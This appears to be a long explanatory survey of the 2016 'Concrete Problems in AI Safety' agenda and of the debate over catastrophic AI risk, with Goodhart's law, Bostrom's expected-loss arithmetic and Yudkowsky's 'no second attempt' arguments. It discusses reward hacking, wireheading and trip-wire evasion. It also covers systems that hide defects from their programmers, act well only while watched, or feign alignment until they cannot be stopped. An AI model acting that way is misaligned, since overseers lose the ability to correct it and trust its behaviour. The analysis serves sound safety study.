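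Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment in which software has to move a block in a room with many vases. The layout changes every time so that the software can't memorise the safe path. The experimenter can see every vase, and can reset the room and try another λ when one breaks, but nobody can reset the biosphere. Turner and colleagues make the same point about a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment. Its designers can correct the objective immediately, but the equipment stays broken. The vase experiment also leaves out plans so unfamiliar that nobody knows which changes to measure.

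### Reward hacking

A side effect is damage that the objective does not account for. In reward hacking, the system earns the reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Amodei and colleagues compare this to finding a bug in the program that calculates the reward. Training reinforces exploiting the bug like any other way of earning reward. They cite a case in which software that imitates evolution was supposed to design a circuit that kept time, but instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer.

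They give six causes:

- The robot can't observe the whole goal. If it earns points for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes.
- The system is complicated. More code and more possible strategies make it likelier that some exploit exists, just as larger programs have more bugs.
- The reward depends on an abstract idea, such as tidiness, which another piece of learned software has to judge. Software of this kind can give absurdly high marks to odd inputs.
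- The designer rewards something that usually goes with success. A robot that cleans well gets through a lot of bleach, but if bleach earns the points, the robot can pour it down the drain.
- The objective feeds on itself. An advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type makes them more popular still, so a brief burst of clicks can keep an ad on top permanently.
- The reward has a physical location. Some sensor or circuit has to compute it, and a system with enough freedom of action could tamper with that circuit. Researchers call this wireheading.

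Some invented numbers illustrate the first cause. An office has ten messes, and the robot earns 1 point for each mess no longer visible. It loses 0.5 points for the effort of cleaning up a mess and 0.1 for covering one with a rug. Cleaning all ten scores 10 − 5 = 5, and covering them scores 10 − 1 = 9. The true value of cleaning is also 5, but the true value of covering is −1, because the effort achieves nothing.

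A robot that hasn't discovered the rug will clean, scoring 5 and doing 5 points' worth of good, so its designers will have no reason to doubt the objective. Once it discovers the rug, its score rises to 9 while the true value drops to −1. Taylor and colleagues warn more generally that a more capable system can do worse at what people care about because it is better at finding loopholes.

The bleach example illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Keith Hoskin reworded the law and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025).

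Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms covered by the slogan. In the regressional kind, the measure contains noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects the errors that inflated them. In the extremal kind, optimizing the measure leads to unusual conditions where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, somebody changes the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who alters grades, or the robot with its bleach. In the adversarial kind, a second party with different aims exploits the measure. The extremal kind is the most worrying for anyone who relies on small trials. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as a sharp change in behaviour as a system is scaled up, which makes it harder to anticipate than ordinary noise.

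In a simple model of how much damage to expect, the measure M equals the true goal G plus an error. Majka and El-Mhamdi calculate the average of G when M is above a very high threshold m. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow bell curves, with variances a and b, that average is about m · a/(a + b). With a = 4 and b = 1, the true goal accounts for about four fifths of a very high score on average. They call this case benign because raising the score still raises the goal, even though the score exaggerates it.

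The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligibly so. The highest scores then come almost entirely from error. Majka and El-Mhamdi solve one case in which large errors tend to accompany small values of the goal, and find that the goal shrinks towards zero as the score rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error's tail is thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. So the harm done by pushing hard on a measure can depend on errors that hardly ever appear in ordinary data.

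Amodei and colleagues suggested a long list of remedies and thought that none would solve the problem alone. These are the main ones.

| Remedy | How it would work | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| An active reward function | A second learning system looks for behaviour that scores well but that a person would mark down | It has to be more powerful than the system it checks |
| Looking ahead | The system loses points for planning to tamper with its reward | It works only for systems that plan with a model of the future |
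| Blinding | Training keeps the system from learning how its reward arises | A more capable system may work it out |
| Careful engineering | Engineers test the code, prove parts of it correct and isolate the reward | Some bugs will escape them |
| A cap on the reward | Wild strategies with huge payoffs stop being worthwhile | The robot can still close its eyes |
| Several rewards | The designer combines different measures, for example by taking the lowest | One trick may fool all of them |
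| A reward fixed in advance | The system can't influence a reward function that has stopped learning | Nor can the reward function learn from later mistakes |
| Trip wires | Engineers plant a weakness and stop the system if it takes advantage | A capable system may spot the trap and cheat elsewhere |

In their agenda, Taylor and colleagues consider a remedy unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing something it could discover, or not thinking of a strategy. The limit on blinding follows from this rule, and trip wires are no better under it.

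Amodei and colleagues recommended experimenting with more realistic versions of the "delusion box", a simulated device that lets software distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be earning reward. They also described a catastrophic case, in which a person supplies the reward and the system has an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get it.

The video game experiment does not involve concealment, since the program exploits the glitch in plain view and the programmers fix it. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system that knows its programmers plan to correct its objective has an incentive to hide the defect, because its current objective is unlikely to be met once they replace it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how over-optimisation grows, but it used models too weak to manipulate their scoring deliberately, and it cautions that its trends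 may not hold for models that can.

### Scalable oversight

Random inspections can discourage the robot from hiding messes under the rug. The robot earns 0.9 points for covering a mess and 0.5 for cleaning it, so the expected fine for covering one must be more than 0.4 points. If somebody checks one mess in ten, the fine for a hidden mess must be more than 4 points. This works as long as the inspector can recognise a hidden mess and has time to look for it.

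Many objectives take a long time to evaluate. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who wants a cleaning robot to maximise how happy the user would be after examining the office for a few hours. Nobody will do that after every cleaning session, so training has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Some judgements are also subtle. Amodei gave Conn's listeners the example of a concert ticket on a desk, which is valuable before the concert and rubbish afterwards. A robot could get this right by asking about every object, but nobody would buy a robot that asked so many questions.

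Amodei and colleagues turned this into a technical problem called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The software sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes (complete attempts at a task), but the experimenter judges it on all of them. It could ignore the episodes where it can't see the reward, but then it would learn very slowly. The aim is for it to learn almost as fast as if it had seen every reward.

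When an agent sees its reward in only some episodes, one approach is to train a second model on those episodes to predict the reward in the rest. The cleaning robot might learn from a few detailed evaluations that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good substitute, and later that visible dirt is another that is easier to check. It would also have to learn when these substitutes fail. Amodei and colleagues hoped that this would encourage openness. If the robot hides dirt under the rug, the user's reaction no longer matches the real reward, and the robot can't use that reaction to predict it.

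"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and showing the software its reward on only a random 10% of episodes. The next test would use Atari video games, where the software would receive the true score only a few times and otherwise have to read it off the screen. Experimenters could make this harder by letting the software change the displayed score but not the real one. Or they could remove the display and let the software ask a few questions, such as how many points it got when an enemy ship blew up.

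In the catastrophic version, a system keeps making important decisions after human feedback has become too slow or too poor to guide it. The Atari test models scarce feedback but not poor feedback, because the game computes an exact score that the experimenter can reveal at any time. If a system designs a drug or runs a company better than its supervisors could, they may still misjudge its work after a few hours of careful inspection, and then there is no true reward to reveal. Taylor and colleagues address this more directly by asking how to train a system to act in ways that help its overseer judge it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which turned several safety problems into miniature test environments, did not include scalable oversight.

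### Safe exploration

A system that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't predict. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Common methods don't distinguish safe experiments from dangerous ones. Some occasionally choose an action at random, and others treat any untried action as promising.

The risk adds up quickly. Suppose the robot has ten possible actions, one of which is putting the mop in the socket, and it picks an action at random one time in ten. The chance of disaster is 1% at each step, but about 63% over 100 steps. Amodei and colleagues note that more purposeful exploration can be even worse, because a bad plan followed consistently may do more harm than scattered random actions.

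Engineers who know the dangers can write rules against them. For example, they can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. But a system that runs a power grid may have too many possible failures to write a rule for each. A more general method is bounded exploration, in which the designer identifies a region where even the worst action does limited damage and lets the system experiment freely inside it. A small drone far above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or a reliable backup program has time to rescue it. With a good enough model of its surroundings, the system can also predict whether an action would take it outside the region.

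Amodei and colleagues proposed toy environments with many pitfalls, physical and abstract, each with enough of a pattern for a careful learner to anticipate it. They wanted a single system that could avoid catastrophe in every environment.

In the catastrophic version, nobody could recover from the first serious mistake, so Critch's objection to trial and error applies. The toy environments don't reproduce this condition, because the software can fail in them thousands of times and start again. They also have known boundaries, whereas nobody knows where the safe region would be for a system that can find new ways to affect the world. Safe exploration also doesn't help much if the objective is wrong. Turner and colleagues point out that a system can avoid every accident in training and still learn to do something thoroughly undesirable.

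### Distributional shift

A robot that learned to clean factory floors may have found that harsh chemicals work well. Those chemicals could do a lot of harm in an office. If the office has pets, which the robot has never seen, it may try to wash them with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to perform well most of the time in unfamiliar surroundings, and to recognise when it is performing badly so that it can slow down or ask for help.

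"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviews a method that gives some training examples more weight than others. If a kind of floor has frequency p₀ in training and p* in use, each training example of it gets a weight of p*/p₀. For example, if 10% of the floors in training had carpet but 50% of those in the office do, each carpet example gets a weight of 5 and each hard-floor example gets a weight of 5/9.

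Reweighting fails when the two places differ too much. If the factory had no carpet, p₀ is zero and there are no examples to reweight. If carpet was very rare, the result depends on a few examples. The method also assumes that the right treatment for a given floor is the same in both places. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption untestable, which is a serious fault in a safety measure because the system can fail without warning. Their proposed experiment therefore tests whether a system can detect its own mistakes. In it, a speech recogniser should become less confident when given noisy or accented speech.

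Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with an old parable in which the US Army trained software to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It did remarkably well until researchers noticed that it had learned to recognise the weather, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one. They add that the Soviets might start disguising their tanks once they learned of the software. Background noise, by contrast, doesn't adapt to a speech recogniser.

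The doomsday scenario includes a larger shift of this kind, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and closely supervised, then gains powers it never had in training. The most extreme example Amodei and colleagues gave was a program that wrongly but confidently detects a power shortage and overloads the grid. Researchers can record accented speech in advance and measure how badly a recogniser handles it, but they can't collect examples of how a system behaves with great power before it has any. A simulation helps only to the extent that the system behaves in it as it would in reality.

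### What the list leaves out

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compare three of the five problems with real cases and find that failures often came from the organisation around the machine. They treat experimental cars on public roads as an example of exploration. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review and correct operators' behaviour, but "they rarely did so", and US accident investigators named the company's inadequate safety culture as the cause.

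The Uber case shows a gap in how the 2016 paper treats human oversight. Amodei and colleagues worried that people would have too little time to check everything or would react too slowly. At Uber, people neglected a check that was already in place. Similarly, the driver in a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in May 2016 could have overridden the car's Autopilot but, according to investigators, relied on it too much. A better exploration algorithm might have prevented either crash, but so might better management or a better way of keeping the driver's attention.

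Raji and Dobbe's other cases fit the categories less neatly. For scalable oversight, they chose a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system relied on official guidelines and published studies, and its advice was often too general to be useful. The case shows the harm in using a poor substitute for the real objective, but the obstacle was privacy law rather than the expense of checking.

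Raji and Dobbe use the Netflix Prize as their example of side effects. The contest, held to improve film recommendations, exposed customers' private records and led to a lawsuit. The harm came from a choice that benefited the company and harmed its customers, not from software behaving unexpectedly. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the 2016 list rests on the assumption of a benevolent designer, and that it also misses harms from building AI, such as poorly paid work labelling data. Amodei and colleagues had limited their paper to accidents and named privacy and fairness among the subjects they left to others. But a reader who took their five problems for the whole of AI safety would miss most of what went wrong at Netflix.

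The list also excludes misuse, which isn't an accident as Amodei and colleagues define it, because the system does what its designer wants. They mention a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system to break into websites, and say that research on such abuse is urgent. Solving all five problems would make AI systems more dependable for criminals as well as honest users.

The paper does not discuss competition between developers, which affects whether anyone would use its remedies. The detour round the vase takes longer, inspections take up people's time, and a robot that stays in a safe region may learn more slowly. A company whose rivals skip these precautions is under pressure to do the same. Taylor and colleagues raise a related concern that if safety methods can't keep up with more capable systems, a gap will open between what people can do safely with AI and what they can do efficiently.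 They credit the point to Christiano, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions deliberate deception only in asides. The cleaning robot might hide from people so that they can't tell it about new messes, and a capable system might recognise a trip wire and do its harm elsewhere. Amodei and colleagues did not treat deception as a separate problem or propose an experiment on it, whereas Taylor and colleagues gave one of their eight topics to systems with no built-in incentive to "manipulate and deceive the operators". The omission was understandable, because no system at the time could have carried out such a plan. But it matters to the five problems because experiments on them rely on a system behaving the same way after a test as during it, so a robot that avoided vases only while somebody was watching would pass.

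## The case for giving catastrophic risk priority

People who think catastrophic AI risk deserves priority for its own sake argue that the worst outcome should weigh heavily when people decide where to put money, talent and political effort. They give three reasons: extinction would be an enormous and permanent loss, very few people were working to prevent it, and nobody could learn from it afterwards, as designers can when a robot breaks a vase in a test. They had no objection to such tests. Each argument can fail without the others. Someone might find the size of the loss decisive and still expect engineers to get plenty of warning, or expect no warning without caring about people born a million years from now.

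### The size of the loss

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only the second war would end human history.

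Bostrom estimates the expected value of reducing extinction risk. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and a life lasts about a century, the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is therefore worth 10⁸ (100 million) lives in expectation. If people settle other planets and minds can run on computers, his estimate of future lives rises to 10⁵². Giving that figure only a 1% chance of being right, he values cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives. His inputs actually give a result ten billion times larger, but the error doesn't affect his argument, because either result would far outweigh anything compared with it.

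Bostrom draws a rule of thumb from this, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The calculation assumes that a life has the same value whenever somebody lives it, and whether or not that person exists yet. Many people reject this. Bostrom thinks other moral views also favour preventing extinction, and cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who regards the human future as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. But he acknowledges that James Lenman argued that it hardly matters when humankind dies out, provided it doesn't happen too soon.

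The argument holds even if we count only people alive today. A 1% chance of an event that kills all 8 billion of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Work that cuts this chance from 1% to 0.99% saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If the work costs $10 million, the size of Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute, that is $12.50 per expected life saved, which would be very cheap.

The hundredth is a guess, though, and the answer depends entirely on it:

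| Share of the 1% risk that the work removes | Expected lives saved | Cost per life if the work costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 800,000 | $12.50 |
| One ten-thousandth | 8,000 | $1,250 |
| One millionth | 80 | $125,000 |
| One hundred-millionth | 0.8 | $12.5 million |

Nobody has measured which row applies to any piece of AI safety research. The true figure could even be negative, if the work speeds up dangerous technology or provokes a foolish law. Including Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives makes the argument look stronger, because the 0.8 in the bottom row becomes a million. But every row then looks worthwhile, so the calculation no longer helps anyone tell a good project from a useless one.

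### Invented probabilities

An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies likens this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God despite one's doubts. The problem is that anyone can make such a wager. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10⁵² lives justifies a research grant, somebody else can invent a one-in-a-trillion chance that the same grant causes the catastrophe, and we can't tell from the arithmetic which claim to believe. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for this kind of ethics, but he doesn't pursue them.

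The usual reply is that the stated probabilities are not tiny. In *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to a collection of papers, Müller (2016) asks the reader to imagine boarding a plane with a 3% chance of crashing, which anybody would get off. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10–20%. An informal poll of experts on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. The British government's Stern Review on climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or 9.5% over a century.

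These figures are weaker support than they look. They cover every cause of extinction, and Bostrom admits that they rely heavily on subjective judgment. Müller wrote "say, 3%" without deriving the number. He also doubted whether rigorous work on superintelligence was possible yet, since researchers knew so little about it, and feared that the field might come to resemble "theological speculation or ideological fervour".

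Bostrom's better answer to people who distrust numbers of this kind is that distrust should not push the numbers towards zero. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million. Suppose one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the disaster has a 1% chance of happening when the analysis is mistaken. The mistakes alone contribute 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, so the overall risk is about eleven times the original estimate. He adds that a person who can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion has reason to stay out of it.

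Even so, the reply about the plane addresses only the chance of a catastrophe, whereas the table above depends on the chance that a particular piece of work prevents one. A passenger who gets off the plane escapes the whole 3% risk for the price of a ticket, but a donor who funds a year of research doesn't know how much risk it removes. The comparison therefore fits a decision not to build the machine better than a decision to study it. The expected-loss argument shows that a society which believes in a 1% risk of extinction would be reckless to have nobody working on it, but it doesn't show how many people should be, or which of them are achieving anything.

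### How few people were working on it

The row in the table makes more sense if a problem is important, almost nobody is working on it, and there is useful work to do. The first people to work on such a problem will probably find the easiest improvements. The funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, chose its causes by these three tests, which it called importance, neglectedness and tractability. On 6 May 2016, it published a post in which its head, Holden Karnofsky, argued for making AI risk a major priority that year.

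In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued that the cause was important because of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance that it would arrive within 20 years at 10% or more, and was more confident that the chance was at least 1%. Such AI could do global damage through misuse, for instance by an authoritarian government, or through an accident in which a capable system pursued a badly specified goal. He thought catastrophic accidents fairly unlikely because people would take precautions, and said that the AI of 2016 posed neither danger. But he judged the stakes high enough to outweigh a 90% chance that none of this would matter for 20 years.

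Research on these risks was neglected. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an earlier overview from the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, found that MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford each had about $1 million a year. Musk's $10 million was the only large private gift. Karnofsky added that the few organisations in the field had little contact with mainstream machine learning, where researchers had little incentive to work on the subject.

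His main reservation had long been tractability. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and work done in 2016 might have nothing to do with the methods that eventually produced it. He changed his mind partly because he now thought it might arrive sooner, and partly because conversations with researchers had convinced him that there were technical problems worth studying anyway. In June he added a link to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for details. He also thought that even if the early research proved useless, funding it would train people who could be useful later.

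Karnofsky tested his plans on AI researchers outside his circle and sought out critics. He asked for 35 conversations and got 25, about three quarters of them with senior people. He met fewer strong skeptics than he expected. That is mildly encouraging for his case, but a few of the prominent researchers he thought most likely to object declined to talk, and most of the rest hadn't given the question much thought. He had some reason to list the danger of an "echo chamber" among his own reservations, since GiveWell's overview names Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt as scientific advisers, and both later co-wrote the paper he recommended. The overlap also shows that supporters of concrete research and supporters of giving catastrophic risk priority were often the same people, or at least paid by the same organization.

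Of the three arguments, only the one from neglect can become false over time. Karnofsky acknowledged that AI companies might eventually pursue every useful line of work and make his grants unnecessary. The leading companies now employ their own safety researchers. Anyone making the argument in 2026 has to name the questions that nobody is working on, and can no longer cite two institutes with a million dollars each as evidence of neglect.

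### No second attempt

Most safety engineering depends on past accidents. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom traced people's habits of managing risk to dangers such as poisonous foods, car crashes and epidemics, which have happened many times and left survivors who could learn from them. In his 2013 paper he called this the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and make a repeat less likely. It fails when the first serious accident leaves nobody to apply the lesson, so precautions against such an accident would have to be right the first time. Bostrom doubted that many institutions could manage this, and warned that clumsy attempts might make things worse by giving governments an excuse for aggression or for oppressive security services.

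In the White House submission that MIRI reprinted, Andrew Critch wrote that to know a computer system is secure, people must "search creatively for ways in which it might fail", and that security teams spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. He called this a "security mindset" and thought machine-learning researchers had too little of it.

The most detailed version from that year is MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the text of a talk by the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. He tells a fable about programmers who build a general AI to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do this only by making people happy. After an upgrade it thinks of injecting people with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for giving anyone drugs, and it seems to work well again. After another upgrade it sees that it could alter people's brains so that they make their own opiates, which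 the penalty doesn't cover. By now it also understands that the programmers would change its goal if they noticed, so it behaves reassuringly until they can no longer stop it.

Yudkowsky offered this scenario to show how a series of repairs could pass every available test and still fail, not as the most likely future. He compared testing a system while it is weak to drawing balls from one barrel. The sample may provide a lot of information about that barrel, but a more capable system is a different barrel. He also compared the difficulty to that of a space probe, where "you may have only one shot" because engineers can't reach the probe after launch.

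He acknowledged that the fable depends on AI becoming able to understand what its programmers intend, and then to outmatch them. A sudden leap in ability would make things worse, but he thought most of the disasters didn't depend on one. In 2016 he described hiding one's aims from programmers as "far beyond what present-day AIs can do". Ten years later, Amodei lists deception and scheming among the behaviours researchers have seen in tests.

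The claim became stronger over time. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". In September 2025, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes the book's central thesis, which applies to any group that builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book supports an extraordinary claim with "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead of extraordinary evidence. The review also describes the thesis as a claim about what AI research will inevitably produce, overlooking the "if" in the title and the condition about techniques.

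A more damaging reply comes from the essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, which accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the argument that it is more than 98% likely. The essay also expresses concern that MIRI's overconfidence has made the whole issue less credible. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) also treats the matter as open. These criticisms weaken the book's claim to certainty much more than they weaken the priority view, because the expected-loss argument, if it works at all, works even at a probability of 1%.

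Yudkowsky (2026) returned to the subject in May with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which answers people who say that developers can always correct a system later. NASA built its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, six years into its work on Mars, engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they permanently lost contact and could not send a correction.

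Another of his examples, about testing, is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that lost contact with Earth in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up over 11 months in zero gravity, a condition that nobody could reproduce on Earth. The engineers lost the probe even though they knew the chemistry and had experience with earlier probes.

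Readers replied to Yudkowsky's essay with objections that others had made to his earlier writing. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper, had complained that Yudkowsky often blurred the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt with the claim that experiments and failures before that attempt can teach them nothing about it. Christiano expected to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". The researcher Sam Marks had pointed out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had never denied any of this, and that what matters is whether people learn enough. That is fair, but the dispute then depends on how much people can learn and how much they need to, and as one commenter noted, the essay has no argument that could settle either. Space probes show that a change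 of conditions can defeat careful engineers, but not how much conditions will change between one AI model and the next.

Another commenter observed that wars offer no second attempt either, yet one side usually wins. A third thought that whether people could try again depends on the kind of failure. A system that schemes to seize power might leave nobody to try again, while one that cheats on its objective might do damage that people survive. So having no second attempt makes a failure worse but not more likely, and anyone who thinks disaster is nearly certain needs further arguments.

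Irreversibility changes what counts as an acceptable risk. An engineer who could start again after each failure would be very happy with a 98% success rate. But if each new generation of systems has a 2% chance of an unrecoverable failure, the chance of getting through 20 generations is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

### What the view asks for beyond experiments

If people can't rely on testing the final system, they need some other reason to trust it. In 2016, MIRI looked to theory for that reason, and Yudkowsky illustrated the approach with the history of computer chess. In the nineteenth century, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly if it had unlimited computing power. After that, people only needed faster methods, and Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years later. Yudkowsky said that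 AI safety was still at Poe's stage, because nobody could write a safe program even with unlimited computing power.

MIRI studied how a system could trust a more capable successor that it had written itself. A program that plays noughts and crosses can check every move its successor might make only if the successor is simple, in which case it can't be much cleverer. In its White House submission, MIRI cited probability theory as a precedent for this kind of theoretical work, since mathematicians developed it long before machine learning and it now supports guarantees about how learning systems behave. The weakness of this approach is that theorists have to guess what kind of system their theory will apply to. When Amodei complains that real models don't single-mindedly pursue one goal, he is partly saying that the theorists guessed wrong.

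People who gave catastrophic risk priority also wanted governments to prepare. In the 2016 submissions to the White House science office (OSTP), the Future of Life Institute asked for at least 5% of AI funding to go to safety and related work. MIRI wanted incentives for developers to cooperate, perhaps in multinational projects, because people who fear losing a race will cut corners. Karnofsky wanted institutions to work out in advance how governments and companies should respond to different scenarios.

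Bostrom, MIRI and Karnofsky all told the government in 2016 that they did not want broad regulation of AI. Bostrom's submission called regulating AI because of long-term concerns "extremely premature and undesirable". MIRI recommended against broad intervention, and Karnofsky thought it would probably do more harm than good. These positions do not fit the caricature that people worried about AI wanted to stop AI research.

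They disagreed about how much the programme of concrete research would achieve. Bostrom urged the government to fund it, and Russell had already asked for experiments on simple systems. Both saw such work as a start on the problem they cared about. Bostrom might have been warier, since he had warned in 2013 that new money would go to minor risks that established researchers could study "using familiar methods". MIRI also recommended the programme but thought it insufficient without basic theory.

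By 2022 Yudkowsky had given up on research arriving in time. Kraus recounts that he announced on April Fool's Day that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". The 2025 book calls for an international suspension of work towards superintelligence. This follows from the same argument as the request for theory, but is made with less time left and less hope. It also has the same difficulty, because, as another reader of the 2026 essay noticed, governments may also have to get a worldwide ban right the first time.

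### The public statements

The view reached a much larger public through short joint statements. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The signatories included Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern machine learning. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. The statement included no estimate of the risk and no remedy, which made it easy for people who agreed on little else to sign.

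The Future of Life Institute's statement of 22 October 2025 went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, as did people from well outside the field, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign. Requiring consensus before anyone builds the system applies the no-second-attempt argument to policy, though the statement doesn't say who would decide whether scientists agree.

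Yudkowsky's position is the title of his April 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. In September Amodei called for developers to slow down, whereas the 2025 statement called for them to stop until most scientists were satisfied.

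## The case that the fears are unfounded

The expected-loss argument multiplies an enormous loss by its probability, and people who thought the fears unfounded disputed the probability. Andrew Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century was roughly one in 10 million, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 800 expected deaths, compared with 80 million for a 1% risk. At Ng's estimate, a $10 million project that removed a hundredth of the danger would cost $1.25 million per expected life saved, and a donor could easily save lives for less elsewhere.

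An estimate as low as Ng's needs very reliable arguments behind it. In Bostrom's example of mistaken analyses, the mistakes alone contribute a risk of one in 100,000, which is a hundred times Ng's figure. The skeptics' arguments justify Ng's confidence only if, alone or together, they rule the scenario out almost completely.

### Intelligence and autonomy

Etzioni responded to Musk and Hawking in a December 2014 essay, excerpted in UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He argued that the popular dystopia was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". Expecting AI to start doing what it wants, he wrote, is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. The US Chamber of Commerce argued more crudely in its 2016 submission to the White House, which MIRI reprinted in part, that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines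 can become sentient.

*What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a 2015 Marginal Revolution collection of similar opinions, also argues that companies have good reason not to build a self-driving car that has its own opinions, asks for a raise or refuses to enter certain neighbourhoods, because nobody wants one. The collection quotes Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, who dismissed "computers suddenly waking up and turning on us" but did worry about software that overreacts to fluctuations in a power grid and cuts off large areas.

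The standard reply also presents human deaths as a side effect. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) does this, as does Hawking's anthill example. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016), a reply to Etzioni, traces the risk to "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives". In this account, people supply the final goal and the machine only works out the steps. AlphaGo's programmers gave it the goal of winning at Go, but it chose moves they had not foreseen.

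Etzioni's argument is stronger as a claim about design. Engineers might build a very capable system that only answers questions. In *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, a forum discussion of his essay, one commenter thought that anyone who believed general intelligence and autonomy were inseparable needed to show it with much more rigour. Nobody had done so. But the danger doesn't require them to be inseparable, because people build goal-directed agents on purpose. A program that books a flight is more useful than one that recommends it, and more useful still if it doesn't ask for approval at every step. Etzioni was right that autonomy is a design decision, but by 2026 the leading AI companies had chosen it and were selling agents.

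### Limits on self-improvement

Dietterich and Horvitz's appeal to computational complexity concerns problems whose difficulty grows much faster than their size. Suppose a planning program has to check all 2ⁿ combinations of *n* yes-or-no choices. If it can handle 40 choices in an hour, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 60 in the same time, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If designing better AI is a problem of this kind, each improvement makes the next one much harder to find. Recalcitrance, the R in Bostrom's equation, then rises steeply, and the intelligence explosion slows to a stop.

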